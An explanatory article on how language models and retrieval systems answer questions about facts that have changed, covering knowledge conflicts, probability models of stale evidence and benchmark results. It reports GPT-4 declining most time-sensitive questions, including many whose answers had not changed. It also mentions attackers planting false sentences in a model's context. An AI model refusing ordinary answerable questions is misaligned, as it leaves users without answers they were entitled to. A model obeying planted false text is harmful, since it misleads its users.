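# How language models weigh old, repeated evidence against new, scarce evidence when facts have changed

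## Facts that change, and where a model's answer comes from

A large language model is a computer program that produces text piece by piece, following patterns learned from an enormous body of writing. Many people now use such models to look things up. An answer can draw on what the model learned from that writing and on any text supplied with the question. Both sources lag behind the world, because most writing on any subject predates the latest change in it. The lag matters for a *changed fact*, one whose correct answer was once A and is now B, such as who holds an office or which treatment doctors recommend.

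The name of Hungary's prime minister is a fact that changed after many years. The party Fidesz came to power in 2010 under Viktor Orbán, according to *Magyar’s first 100 days in office* (2026), a commentary from the Warsaw research institute OSW. For the next sixteen years, almost any page that named the country's current prime minister named Orbán. He lost an election to Péter Magyar in April 2026, and Magyar took office on 9 May, according to an Italian news article published that day, Il Post's *Per Péter Magyar il difficile arriva adesso* (2026). Magyar was still in office on 24 October, when Petrov (2026) described his government in *Hungary Politics Explained, Who Holds Power in 2026*. The right answer to "Who is the prime minister of Hungary?" is now Magyar, but the great majority of writing on the subject names Orbán.

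### The question on its way through a system

To train a model, its developers collect text, have the model predict each next piece of it, and adjust the model's *weights*, which are billions of internal numbers, so that the predictions improve. After training on thousands of articles in which "Hungarian Prime Minister" comes just before "Viktor Orbán", the model gives that name a high probability after those words, but its weights hold no dated record of the articles that anyone can look up. *Parametric memory* is what a model can answer from its trained weights alone, and a *closed-book test* probes it by asking a question without supplying any documents.

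A model's *training cutoff* is the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. From then on, according to *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026), what the model knows stays frozen in its parameters. A model with a cutoff in January 2026 cannot have learned from its training data that Magyar became prime minister. A model with a cutoff in July 2026 may have been trained on two months of pages about Prime Minister Magyar and sixteen years of pages about Prime Minister Orbán.

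The other source of an answer is the *context*, all the text given to the model with the question, including instructions, earlier conversation and any documents. Many systems use *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), which searches a document store and places the results in the context before the model answers. This is useful when facts change because an operator can add an article to the store on the afternoon of 9 May without changing the weights. But the old articles are usually still in the store.

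Before anyone asks a question, software converts the source pages to clean text and cuts them into chunks of a few sentences or a section each. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) advises keeping headings, authorship and timestamps as metadata at this stage. A news page has its date at the top, so a chunk from the fourth paragraph may contain only "the prime minister told reporters on Tuesday". If the chunk loses its timestamp, the model that later reads it cannot determine which Tuesday is meant.

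*Question Decomposition for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes a common design for the search that comes next. One encoder turns the question into a vector (a list of numbers), and another turns each chunk into a vector of the same length. The program multiplies the two vectors entry by entry, adds the products to get a similarity score, and keeps the *k* chunks with the highest scores. Time is not part of this score, so a 2016 sentence about Prime Minister Viktor Orbán is about as similar to the question now as it was then. If *k* is five, five such sentences can fill every place.

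A second model, called a *re-ranker*, may then reorder the retrieved documents before the answering model sees them. It processes the question and a chunk together, whereas the first search compares vectors that the encoders made separately. The re-ranker judges relevance more finely but takes more computation, so systems apply it only to the shortlist. It can move the one article about Magyar from fifth place to first, but only if the search returned that article. The system then puts the best chunks into the prompt beside the question, and the model writes its answer, often with citations.

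Tang and colleagues distinguish pipelines, in which a designer fixes the order of the steps, from agents, in which the model's output determines whether to search, what to search for and how often. One design saves money by searching only when the model reports that it can't already answer the question. Tang and colleagues point out that models are bad at assessing this. A changed fact seems close to the worst case for such a design, because sixteen years of consistent text about Orbán make a search look unnecessary.

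### Where the old version meets the new one

Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs*, sort the resulting disagreements by where the two versions sit.

A model's weights can hold both the old and the new answer to a question. This is called an *intra-memory conflict*, and it leads the model to give different answers when the question is reworded. A model trained on text up to July 2026 might answer "Orbán" to the plain question about Hungary's prime minister and "Magyar" when the question mentions the 2026 election. *DYNAMICQA* (Marjanović, Yu and colleagues, 2024) explains this in terms of probabilities. The model can put most of its probability on one answer if the training text always pairs the question with that answer, but several answers compete if the text contains several versions. The paper also distinguishes *temporal* facts, which change over time, from *disputable*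 facts, which depend on the viewpoint. This distinction is useful here because a date settles which version is right only for temporal facts.

A *context-memory conflict* is a disagreement between a supplied document and the model's parametric memory. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) give an example from football. Argentina's men were world champions from 2022 until Spain beat them in the 2026 final, so a model trained before that final has Argentina as champions in its weights, and a sentence about the final in the prompt contradicts this. The model should usually follow the prompt, but Fouilhé and colleagues note that an attacker can plant a false sentence there, and a model that always followed the prompt would be easy to mislead. In *When Facts Change*, Wallat, Nejdl and Sikdar focus on conflicts that arise because a fact changed after the training cutoff, and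 ask whether the changeability of a fact can help a model resolve them.

Both versions can also appear in the model's context. If the search returns a March 2026 article about Prime Minister Orbán and a June 2026 article about Prime Minister Magyar, the result is an *inter-context conflict*, a disagreement between two or more pieces of text in the same context. This conflict would exist even if the model had learned nothing about Hungary in training.

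Xu and colleagues call conflicts inevitable with RAG, because retrieval supplies new text but leaves the model's old weights unchanged. A system that answers the Hungarian question from a mixed store can easily have all three kinds of conflict at once.

### Stale reports, false reports and dates

*Stale evidence* is a report that was true when written but no longer holds, unlike a false report, which was never true. Xu and colleagues treat outdated information and misinformation as separate causes of conflict, and *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) lists temporal conflict and misinformation as two of six types.

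The usual defences against falsehood are to prefer reputable sources and to look for agreement among them, but neither filters out facts that have become outdated. Old articles about Prime Minister Orbán pass both checks because good newspapers wrote them, they agree with one another, and they were right when they were published. An operator also can't simply delete them like a hoax, because they are still the best available source for answering "Who was prime minister in 2019?"

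In 2025, the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC had journalists check the answers of AI assistants. When asked what NATO does, Microsoft's Copilot cited a 2022 video about the first NATO meeting after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The video contained no errors, but the Italian broadcaster Rai said in a comment published by the EBU and BBC that the answer would have been fine the day after the meeting but not three years later.

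A record of when each statement holds would make the problem tractable. *The Geometry of Forgetting* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) represents a changing fact as a series of entries, each with a holder, a start date and an end date. The holder is the correct answer from the start date up to, but not including, the end date. For Hungary's prime minister, the last two entries are Orbán, from 2010 to 9 May 2026, and Magyar, from 9 May 2026 with no end date yet. On this view, the question "Who is the prime minister?" is incomplete without a time, and in ordinary speech people assume the time is "now".

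The period between the two dates is the statement's *validity interval*, which is distinct from the date the statement was written. For example, an article of 20 April 2026 that called Orbán the prime minister was correct, although he had already lost the Hungarian election. A program that took the winner's name from the newest article would have named Magyar as prime minister about three weeks too early. The opposite mistake is also possible, because a history of the Orbán years published in November 2026 would be newer than nearly everything else in the store but would describe an interval that had ended. Even the date of writing can be ambiguous. The web page of OSW's commentary has a publication date of 19 August and a modification date of 26 August, neither of which is the date Magyar took office.

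An open interval creates another difficulty. Petrov's article establishes that Magyar was in office on 24 October, but not that he is still in office on the day a reader asks.

### Four failures behind one wrong answer

DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* records that, during the same exercise, ChatGPT named Olaf Scholz as Germany's chancellor a month after Friedrich Merz had taken office. A user who sees such an answer can tell that something went wrong, but not where. The obvious summary figure is the *stale-answer rate*, the share of questions about changed facts that the model answers with the old value. It has the same limitation because it combines at least four different faults.

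Stale answers also take some care to count, because a wrong answer about a changed fact may be invented rather than outdated. Elbadry and colleagues give examples of both from a Llama 2 model with a September 2022 cutoff. When asked who governs Pennsylvania in 2024, the model named Tom Wolf, who governed until Josh Shapiro replaced him. When asked who coaches the Croatian football club NK Lokomotiva in 2026, it gave a name that is not in the club's record of coaches. Distinguishing outdated answers from invented ones requires a full list of past correct answers.

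The simplest fault is that the model never learned the new fact. A model with a cutoff before 9 May 2026 cannot have learned that Magyar is prime minister, so rewording the question will not produce that answer. Someone has to supply a document containing the fact or change the model's weights.

A model with a later cutoff may have learned the new fact and still prefer the old one. Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, call this *parametric temporal conflict* and define it by two conditions on the probabilities that the model assigns:

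- P(old answer | question) > P(new answer | question)
- P(new answer | question with a date) ≫ P(old answer | question with a date)

To apply the definition, Hossain and colleagues ask the model twice, once plainly and once with a date inside the new holder's term, as in "As of July 2026, who was the prime minister of Hungary?" They count the fact as absent unless the dated question gives the new answer an average log-probability of at least −3 per token (a token is a word or part of one), or roughly 5% for each. They object that the standard remedies, retrieval and retraining, both treat the fact as missing. If the model already has it, putting a date in the question may be enough.

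A correct answer to the dated question is more informative than a wrong one, because a wrong answer could mean either that the model never stored the fact or that it stored the fact and cannot recall it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) separates these two cases, which accuracy scores do not distinguish. Its lenient test for storage is whether the model can finish the sentence when given the original passage up to the answer. The test uses facts that do not change, so anyone adapting it for Hungary should take the passage from an article written after 9 May, since an earlier one would encourage the model to give the earlier name.

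The remaining faults arise only in systems that search. The model may never have received the new document, because nobody added it to the store, the old articles outscored it, or the model did not run a search. The list of retrieved chunks shows whether the document was missing. Muthyam (2026), in *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, measures retrieval as the share of questions for which at least one retrieved chunk comes from the right source passage. Muthyam matches on the passage rather than the answer's wording because short answers turn up in unrelated text. Matching on wording would be especially misleading in the Hungarian case, since *magyar* is also the Hungarian word for "Hungarian". Cutting pages into chunks can also destroy the answer before any search. These faults need to be fixed in the store, the search and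 the ranking, because a better answering model would still receive the wrong articles.

The search can also find the new document without the answer using it. Muthyam's measures separate two causes. A chunk can be retrieved but then left out because the prompt has limited room, which can be detected by checking whether the answer appears in the assembled prompt. If it does appear and the model still gives the old name, the problem is how the model uses its context. Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, notes that models often ignore context that conflicts with what they learned in training. The EBU and BBC report what looks like an example. In May 2025, Google's Gemini described Donald Trump's return to the presidency as only a possibility, while citing a White House page that had it right. Improving the search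 would not have helped. The operator has to present the new document differently in the prompt or use a model that follows its context more closely.

A correct answer can also hide a faulty search. If the training data of a model with a recent cutoff leads it to answer "Magyar" rather than "Orbán", it will be correct even when the search returns only articles about Orbán, and no one will notice the broken search until the next prime minister takes office.

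## Working out how much weight old and new reports deserve

A thousand articles from 2023 that call Viktor Orbán prime minister are overwhelming evidence that he governed Hungary in 2023. Another thousand from the same year would make that more certain, but they would not make it more likely that he governs today. The chance that he still does depends on how long facts of this kind last.

### The chance that a report still holds

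Suppose that a fact changes at a constant rate of λ per year. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies waiting times, calls this a constant *hazard rate*. A report that was true when written and is now *a* years old still holds with probability

e^(−λa)

The mean lifetime of such a fact is 1/λ. Its *half-life*, the age at which the probability that it still holds falls to one half, is (ln 2)/λ, or about 0.69 of the mean. A mean lifetime of four years gives a rate of 0.25 per year and a half-life of about 2.8 years. A three-year-old report of that fact still holds with probability e^(−0.75), or about 0.47.

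The formula is older than language models. Dean and Kanazawa used it for a robot foreman in a factory in *Probabilistic Causal Reasoning* (2013), a version of which they presented in 1988. Most planning programs of the time treated a statement as true until something made it false. Dean and Kanazawa objected that a program often cannot foresee what will make a statement false. A commuter who leaves a newspaper on a train can be fairly sure it will be gone the next day without knowing who will take it or when. So they gave each kind of fact its own decay curve. In one example, the chance that a truck was still waiting at the dock fell by 5% every 15 minutes, a half-life of about three hours and 20 minutes. The truck is either there or not, and *Possibilistic decreasing persistence* (2013) points out that only our belief declines gradually.

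Search engines can use the same curve as a recency score, as in *Time-Decayed Vector Search in the Rhythm of TANGO* (Wei, Luo and colleagues, 2027). The curve also applies to the time between a system's answer and the action based on it. *Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action* (Merimi, Bakkali and Sakat, 2026) describes an assistant that picks a restaurant at 13:05 for a dinner at 20:30, before the grid operator announces a power cut in that district. If such facts last 24 hours on average, one that is true at 13:05 has only a 73% chance of still being true at 20:30.

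### Ten old reports against one new one

Suppose ten reports from three years ago say A, and one report from last week says the fact has changed. Reports like the new one appear in 95% of cases where the fact has changed and in 5% of cases where it has not. The mean lifetime of such a fact is four years.

If the old reports are about as accurate as the new one, ten of them leave almost no doubt that the answer was A three years ago. The chance that it has changed since is 1 − 0.47, or about 0.53, which gives odds of 1.12 to 1. Bayes' rule multiplies these odds by the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more likely the new report is if the answer has changed than if it hasn't. Here the ratio is 0.95/0.05 = 19. The resulting odds are about 21 to 1, so the chance of a change is about 0.955.

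A thousand old reports would give the same answer, because they only establish what was true three years ago. Having only one old report would hardly change the answer. If A and B were equally plausible to begin with, the chance would then be 0.959.

A program that counts all eleven reports as evidence about the present, each worth a factor of 19, gets odds of 19^9 to 1, or about 320 billion to 1, for the wrong answer, because ten reports support it and one opposes it. This calculation would be correct if the fact could not change. A single article from last week saying that A still holds, however, would exactly cancel the new report and return the chance of a change to 0.53.

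Rosen, Mason and Leonard, in *Towards Lifelong Feature-Based Mapping in Semi-Static Environments*, worked out the general version for robots that map places where objects come and go. Their *persistence filter* computes the probability that an object is still there from dated sightings and the detector's rates of missed objects and false alarms. In simulations, they compared it with the rule of always believing the latest sighting. The filter was better at deciding which objects to delete from the map. The simple rule had a lower average error in belief than a filter without advance knowledge of the objects' lifetimes only when the detector seldom erred or the robot seldom came back. Believing the newest report is therefore a reasonable shortcut only if the sources are reliable.

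### When doubting a lone new report is right

With a mean lifetime of 100 years, the same eleven reports favor A instead. The chance of a change within three years is only 0.03, and the new report raises it to 0.37. Out of 1,000 such facts, about 30 would have changed, and the source would correctly report about 28 of those changes. It would also report about 49 false changes among the other 970. If changes are rare enough, a source that is right 95% of the time, whether or not the fact has changed, can still be wrong about most of the changes it reports.

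The break-even point in this example is a mean lifetime of about 58 years. A second independent report would raise the chance for the fact with a 100-year mean lifetime to 0.92, but an article copied from the first wouldn't change it.

The false-alarm rate matters just as much. Five per cent is a high rate to assume for an official gazette. If the gazette falsely announced a change in only one case in 10,000, a single notice would raise the chance that the 100-year fact had changed to 0.997. Scepticism is justified when changes are rare and the source often announces changes that did not happen, but the amount of old text does not justify it.

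Forgery lowers the same likelihood ratio. Suppose somebody plants an announcement of a change in a fifth of cases, whether or not a change has happened. An announcement then appears in 96% of cases with a change and 24% of cases without one, so the ratio drops from 19 to 4.

| Mean lifetime | Chance of change before the new report | After the new report | After it, if a fifth of cases have a planted report |
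|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.95 | 0.997 | 0.99 |
| 4 years | 0.53 | 0.955 | 0.82 |
| 25 years | 0.11 | 0.71 | 0.34 |
| 100 years | 0.03 | 0.37 | 0.11 |

If someone then proves that this report was a forgery, the chance of a change in the four-year case returns to 0.53, not to zero, because the old reports are still as old. The system should therefore look for another source rather than confidently answering A again. The same applies if the report was an honest mistake and someone corrects it.

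The calculation assumes that the rate is constant, that the fact changes at most once, that the date on each report is the date it describes, and that the reports err independently. It also ignores the absence of other reports. If a country changes its prime minister, every newspaper reports it, so an announcement that no other outlet has repeated a week later is suspicious. Suppose there was an 80% chance that other outlets would have covered a real change by now, and none has. This multiplies the odds of a change by 0.2 and lowers the probability in the four-year case from 0.955 to 0.81.

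### Estimating how long facts last

If the rate of change λ is constant, the standard estimate of it is the number of changes divided by the total time observed. That total has to include the time observed for facts that have not changed yet, whose lifetimes statisticians call *censored*. For example, averaging only completed terms of office leaves out leaders who are still in power, and so tends to underestimate how long leaders last.

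Medical guidelines offer unusually good data on how long advice stays current. McFarlane, Mercer and colleagues (2024), in *Lifespan of COVID‐19 living guideline recommendations*, followed 1,182 COVID-19 recommendations from NICE, the British guideline body, between March 2020 and August 2022. Advice on drugs lasted a median of 335 days, compared with 775 days for advice on other treatments. An earlier analysis of ordinary NICE guidelines found a median of 60 months. A single estimate of how long medical advice lasts would therefore be badly wrong for much of it.

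These figures can also be used to check the assumption of a constant rate. Across all the recommendations, McFarlane and colleagues report about 0.0015 updates or withdrawals per day, which implies a half-life of about 450 days. In fact, half the recommendations took 739 days to lapse, and another quarter lapsed within the next six weeks, so NICE evidently changed many of them in batches. For advice of this kind, the date of the last review may be a better guide than a smooth curve to whether the advice is still current. NICE also took an average of 29 days to publish an update after deciding on it, and the official text contained the old advice until then.

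Edit histories cover far more subjects. Karhade (2026), in *Not All Memories Age the Same*, extracted 11,157 statements from the revisions of 107 Wikipedia articles and measured how long each one lasted before a clearly different version replaced it. Opening sentences had a median life of 43 days, while entries in the summary boxes lasted about ten years. But editors can rewrite an opening sentence without changing a fact. The NICE data have a similar weakness, since some updates only repaired links or clarified wording. Both datasets are more reliable for comparing how long different facts last than for estimating exact lifetimes.

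Karhade also tested a store that applies one decay rate to everything. On artificial data, it ranked current facts 18 times worse than a store that ignored time, because it ranked permanent facts too low for being old. Using separate rates for different kinds of fact fixed this problem but did not clearly work better than ignoring time.

In nearly all of Karhade's groups, statements that had already lasted a long time were less likely to change than new ones. The exception was chemotherapy drugs, which doctors give in courses of fixed length. A *Weibull* curve, e^(−(t/τ)^κ), describes this pattern with one extra number, κ. At κ = 1 the rate of change is constant, and below 1 it falls with age. Karhade's values for Wikipedia ran from 0.17 to 0.70. If κ is 0.5 and the mean lifetime is still four years, a fact that was new when the old reports appeared has a 0.71 chance of having changed three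 years later. A fact that had already held for sixteen years has a 0.22 chance. The new report is still more likely to be right in both cases, with probabilities of 0.98 and 0.85.

Wikidata, a public database of facts, often records start and end dates for offices. Elbadry and colleagues used it to build day-level timelines for 1,342 facts about heads of government, coaches, chairs and owners. They chose these four relations partly because the holders change often, so the average tenure in their data would be too short for offices in general. According to *Understanding Wikidata Qualifiers* (2026), a statement without dates may be unable to change, may hold for the subject's whole existence, or may simply hold now.

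Many facts have no such history, so a program has to guess from the wording how long they will stay true. Zhang and Choi (2023), in *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts*, called this task *fact duration prediction*. They added the word "lasting" and two blanks to a statement, and trained a small language model to fill the blanks with a duration. The training data came from Wikidata timelines and from news phrases such as "a new 12 month contract". On real search questions, 65% of the predictions fell within three years of the true duration, compared with 11% for always guessing the average. The mean error was still more than eight years, so some misses were very large.

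Of their 322 test questions, 48% had a different answer in 2021 than in 2018. If answers changed at a single constant rate, that would imply a mean lifetime of about 4.5 years, close to the four years in the example above. But the questions came from a set selected for answers that depend on time.

Zhang and Choi then multiplied a question-answering system's confidence by the predicted chance that the fact had not changed since the system was trained. This reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.27 to 0.13 for a system that answered from memory, and from 0.43 to 0.24 for one that searched an old copy of Wikipedia. Estimating how long a fact will stay true is more useful to the user than refusing most questions, as GPT-4 did when they tested it. It declined to answer 86% of the questions, including 79% of those whose answers had not changed.

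Zhang and Choi's method ignores when a fact began. This is harmless if the fact has a constant rate of change, because its age then doesn't affect its chance of changing, but it is a mistake for facts that last a fixed term. If a four-year term began in 2015 and the model's data ends in 2018, a question in 2020 comes only two years after the data but a year after the term ended. Zhang and Choi acknowledge this limit, and also that typical durations can shift, as when builders start breaking the record for the tallest building more often.

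Later work has refined the task in several directions:

- *Temporal Validity Change Prediction* (2024) found that a third of its sampled statements contained two or more pieces of information with different lifespans. A lifetime therefore belongs to a statement, and one figure for a whole document is too crude.
- *Chronocept* (2025) treats validity as a probability distribution over time. This can handle statements that become true later, such as an announcement in April of who will take office in May.
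- The annotators of *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?* (2025) sorted questions into those with lasting answers and those without, and mostly treated facts unchanged for 20 to 30 years as established. As the table shows, a new report deserves belief even against a fact with a mean lifetime of 25 years, if forgery is rare.
- *STALE* (2026) asks a language model for the latest plausible date on which a person's recorded situation still applies. That is an upper limit, and a system that used it as the mean lifetime would trust old entries for too long.

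Small differences in wording can also indicate whether an old report still holds. Panthi, Yeamin and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Consolidation Flattens the Temporal Shape of User Facts*, gave three models notes that were eight months old. On a scale of 0 to 100, the models rated "is working at" 16 to 32 points less likely to still hold than "works at". But when models wrote such notes themselves, they turned the temporary form into the permanent one in 210 of 381 pairs, and never did the reverse. A system that summarises its documents before storing them can lose this evidence.

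Elbadry and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of six models to pick out facts that had changed since each model's training cutoff. Given one changed and one unchanged fact, it scored the changed one higher 83% to 95% of the time, depending on the model. The training data cannot include changes that happened after the cutoff, so the classifier presumably detects some sign of how changeable a fact looked at the time.

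When there is no estimate of the rate, Rosen and colleagues recommend averaging over a wide range of rates, with equal weight on each doubling. If the mean lifetime could be anything from one year to 100 years, the chance that the fact in the worked example has changed is 0.36 before the new report and 0.91 after it. So counting votes isn't justified just because the lifetime is unknown.

### Facts that return to an earlier value

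Donald Trump was president of the United States until January 2021 and has been again since January 2025. A program that had permanently ruled him out as president in 2021 would have been wrong four years later. The persistence filter has the same weakness because it treats a vanished object as gone forever, as Saavedra-Ruiz, Nashed and colleagues (2025) note in *Perpetua*. They add a matching filter for reappearance, and the combined model can learn, for instance, that an office door is open on weekdays and closed at weekends.

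For a fact that switches back and forth between two values, Glaze, Kable and Gold (2015), in *Normative evidence accumulation in unpredictable environments*, give the best possible rule. Let *p* be the current probability of A, and *H* the chance of a switch before the next report. Just before that report arrives, the probability of A is

p(1 − H) + (1 − p)H

The new report then multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, as before. The odds carried forward cannot exceed (1 − *H*)/*H*, however much evidence for A has piled up. With a 10% chance of a switch, that limit is 9 to 1. Adding up all the evidence is correct only when *H* is zero, and using only the latest report is correct only when *H* is one half. People seem to manage something in between. In a similar task in *Individual differences in belief updating and phasic arousal*, 77% of participants did better than they would have by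 adding up all the evidence, and 88% did better than they would have by using only the latest report.

In the worked example, if the fact switches in either direction once every four years on average, the chance that the answer now differs from A is 0.39 before the new report and 0.92 after it. Allowing the fact to switch back makes a larger difference for very old reports. A 50-year-old report of A is good evidence that A no longer holds if the fact can change only once, but almost no evidence either way if it can switch back and forth.

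The right model depends on the fact. A road that is either open or closed needs the switching model. A prime minister's successor is usually someone new, so the one-way model is close enough, as long as the system can still accept a new report that names a former prime minister.

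## Testing what a model answers from memory alone

Testing a model's memory of changed facts requires the old answer to each question, the new answer and the date of the change. Few published test sets include all three, and any test set about the present goes out of date.

### Where the questions come from

FreshQA is a set of 600 human-written questions on mixed topics, with answers that its maintainers reissue in dated editions. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) used the edition of 21 April 2026 and kept 147 questions whose answers never change, 127 whose answers change slowly and 144 whose answers change fast. It also reused answers from earlier editions as plausible wrong answers, which is an easy way to recover old values. People still have to sort questions by how fast their answers change. In *How often do Answers Change?* (2026), models that sorted questions into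 12 such classes got the rough order right but not the finer distinctions.

RealTimeQA, which began in 2022, keeps adding questions about current events. Other test sets come from comparing versions of a reference work. TemporalWiki tracks changes between successive snapshots of Wikipedia and Wikidata. For EvolvingQA, the test set of *Carpe Diem* (2023), a language model wrote questions about the differences between Wikipedia snapshots. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) reports that EvolvingQA has 23,283 questions about edited facts and 49,504 about unchanged ones. EvolveBench takes 1,640 questions from the Wikidata histories of 132 subjects, which its makers partly updated by hand.

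In *Question Answering under Temporal Conflict*, Özer and Yıldız (2025) built Temporal Wiki (a different test set from TemporalWiki, spelled as one word) by turning dated facts into questions, such as which team LeBron James played for in 2014. They paired each question with the earliest version of the Wikipedia page from the following year. Without the page, Llama 3.1 70B answered 62% of the questions correctly, Llama 3 8B 43% and Mistral 7B 36%. Each question names a year, so its answer does not expire, but the score measures memory of history and does not show which team the model would name if asked about today. Their second test set, Unified Clark, tests reading rather than memory, because it gives the model all the dated news articles about a person in one document and asks for every team that person has played for.

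### How a test set goes out of date

If a question asks about the present, its answer key becomes wrong as soon as the fact changes again. Phan and Nguyen built their test on a reform of 1 July 2025, in which Vietnam merged its 63 provinces into 34 and redrew nearly all of its wards. By September 2026, three provinces had become centrally run cities, and four of the 7,995 test items were no longer correct.

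Outdated answers are harder to interpret in newer models because they can have a different cause. A change in 2023 came after the training cutoff of that year's models, so an outdated answer meant the model had never learned the new fact. A current model has been trained on years of text about the same change. If it still gives the old answer, it may have learned both answers but be more likely to produce the old one.

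In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) published the program that makes their questions, so anyone can rerun it with a later date. The program extracts changes from primary sources. They used it to collect 225 facts that changed after 16 February 2026, the latest training cutoff among the models they tested. Each fact has an outdated value and a current one. For example, PayPal's chief executive was Alex Chriss until Enrique Lores took over on 1 March 2026.

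OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna gave the current value in 24 of 103 answers without searching, although the changes took effect after its cutoff. Evidently some new values can be guessed, so a score of 20% on recent changes does not prove that a model has learned any of them.

### Why old and new answers need separate scores

Accuracy alone does not distinguish outdated answers from invented ones. In *Search From the Start* (2026), a small model with 1.4 billion weights answered 10.2% of 500 FreshQA questions correctly without searching. It got 17.6% of the never-changing questions right and 5.3% of the fast-changing ones. The model got most of the never-changing questions wrong even though their answers could not be outdated, so its errors on the fast-changing questions may not be mostly outdated answers either. Without the earlier correct answers, nobody can tell how much of the difference between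 the two scores is due to changed facts.

Phan and Nguyen sorted each answer about a province by whether it named only the new province, only the old one, both, or neither. They also asked about places the reform did not affect, so they could distinguish outdated answers from a general lack of knowledge about Vietnamese geography.

The groups matter because models with similar accuracy can differ in what they know. On the full set of 7,995 items, seven small models that had not learned of the reform were right 32% to 35% of the time and gave an outdated answer 49% to 53% of the time. Five models that had learned of it were right 37% to 65% of the time and gave an outdated answer 8% to 47% of the time. The least accurate of these five was only two points more accurate than the best of the seven.

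Scoring needs a rule for answers that mention both the old and the new value. "It was Orbán until May 2026, and is now Magyar" is a good answer, but a program that takes the first name would count it as outdated. Phan and Nguyen had this problem. They read a sample of 200 answers and judged that about a third of those that named the old province first settled on the new one.

The test also needs a rule for counting refusals. Walters and colleagues leave them out when they calculate accuracy, which is reasonable if the table also shows how often each model refused. Suppose a model refuses 80 of 100 questions, gets 15 right and gives the old value for five. Its stale-answer rate is 5% of all questions but 25% of the questions it answered.

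### What current models score

Many of the best-known scores for questions about recent events come from systems that search, so they do not measure what a model can answer from memory. For example, *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) reports that the best systems scored about 60% on RealTimeQA in 2022 and in the low 80s by 2024, and that the best chatbots it tested in 2026 got about 95% on fresh news questions.

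Phan and Nguyen's study tests what 67 models, many released in 2026, answer from memory alone. A typical question gives an address in the old form, such as a commune in the former province of Bà Rịa–Vũng Tàu, and asks which province the place is in. The new answer is Ho Chi Minh City.

To find out which models had learned of the reform, Phan and Nguyen asked about 80 places, beginning each question with "after the 2025 reorganization". A model passed if it gave the new province, and no other, for at least half of the places. Twenty models passed, including only one of the 26 that Phan and Nguyen ran on their own machines. The other 25 gave the new province at most 5% of the time.

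Of the 20 models that knew of the reform, 14 named only the new province in at most 11% of their answers when the question did not mention the reform. When the question began with "as of" and a recent month, the new province appeared in up to 100% of answers. Claude Opus 5.5 did better than those 14, with 41 of 80 answers correct when the question mentioned neither the reform nor a date, although it reasoned before almost every answer.

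The address in the question contains the name of the old province, so a model could copy it. Phan and Nguyen therefore also used 80 addresses without the province, so that models had to recall it from memory. With reasoning switched off, 10 of 12 models still gave only the old province 68% to 100% of the time, even though their instructions stated the day's date.

The models had also learned the reform unevenly. GPT-6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 correctly named the successor of all 29 provinces that had merged into a province with another name. But when asked which new ward had replaced an old one, they were right only 40%, 65% and 46% of the time, even when the question mentioned the reform. Other models correctly gave the new province for 68% to 84% of places and the new ward for at most 4%. So a few correct answers about the main change are poor evidence that a model has learned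 its consequences.

### Does the old answer win because it was repeated more?

Text about the 63 provinces built up over many years, while text about the 34 has existed only since 2025. The models probably give the old answers because those answers appear far more often in their training data.

There is good evidence that repetition helps a model learn a fact. In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied OLMo-7B, a model whose training text is public. For 1,197 facts in 12 languages, they counted the training documents that mention both the subject and the answer, such as France and Paris. The logarithm of this count correlated at 0.93 with the probability that the model recalled the fact. The count predicts recall of individual facts less reliably. In English, the best simple rule was to predict that the model knows a fact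 if the count is at least 108, which was right for 82% of the facts.

In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) trained models on a version of Wikipedia in which they had labelled every mention of a person, place or thing. Their models correctly answered 7.4% of questions overall, but 66% of those whose subject and answer often appeared together. How often the two appeared together predicted accuracy better than the popularity of the subject's Wikipedia page. Özer and Yıldız likewise found that models were more accurate on facts that had changed often, and suggest this is because pages about those facts were more common in the training data. Fouilhé and colleagues report that, across 31 models, frequent mentions of a subject tend to make a model keep its remembered answer when the prompt contradicts it.

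However, these results concern whether a model can recall one answer. They do not show that a model choosing between two competing answers gives the one that appears in more documents. Gottesman and colleagues also found that frequency does not fully explain recall, because their model forgot some very frequent facts between checkpoints and learned some rare ones. Recall also seemed to depend on when a fact appeared in training and whether the text named both parties explicitly.

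Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, come closer to testing competing answers. They continued training Qwen2.5 models of four sizes on statements about 52 subjects. Some statements were true and others gave a fixed false alternative, such as that the tiger is the fastest animal. The researchers varied the share of false statements and checked which answer the models preferred.

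| False share of the added statements | Cases in which the models preferred the false answer |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | more than 55% |

The proportion of true to false statements clearly affects the models' preferences, but equal numbers did not produce equal preferences, presumably because the true answers had already appeared many times in the models' original training data. Preferences stayed steady for long stretches and then flipped suddenly. With only false statements, the shift was visible after about 100,000 tokens.

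This experiment has three weaknesses as evidence about changed facts. Its false answers were never true, so they can't be reconciled with the true ones by assigning them to different dates. Raising the number of false statements also lowered the number of true ones, so the effect of either number alone is unknown. Finally, the false statements came after the original training, so they were more recent as well as more frequent. When a fact changes, the old answer is usually more frequent but the new one is more recent, and the experiment can't show which advantage is stronger.

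*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) warns about comparing answers in pairs. Suppose half of the training text gives the correct answer and the rest is spread evenly over five wrong ones. A model that exactly reproduces these frequencies gives the correct answer a probability of 50% and each wrong one 10%. The correct answer then wins every pairwise comparison, even if the model has no special ability to recognise the truth.

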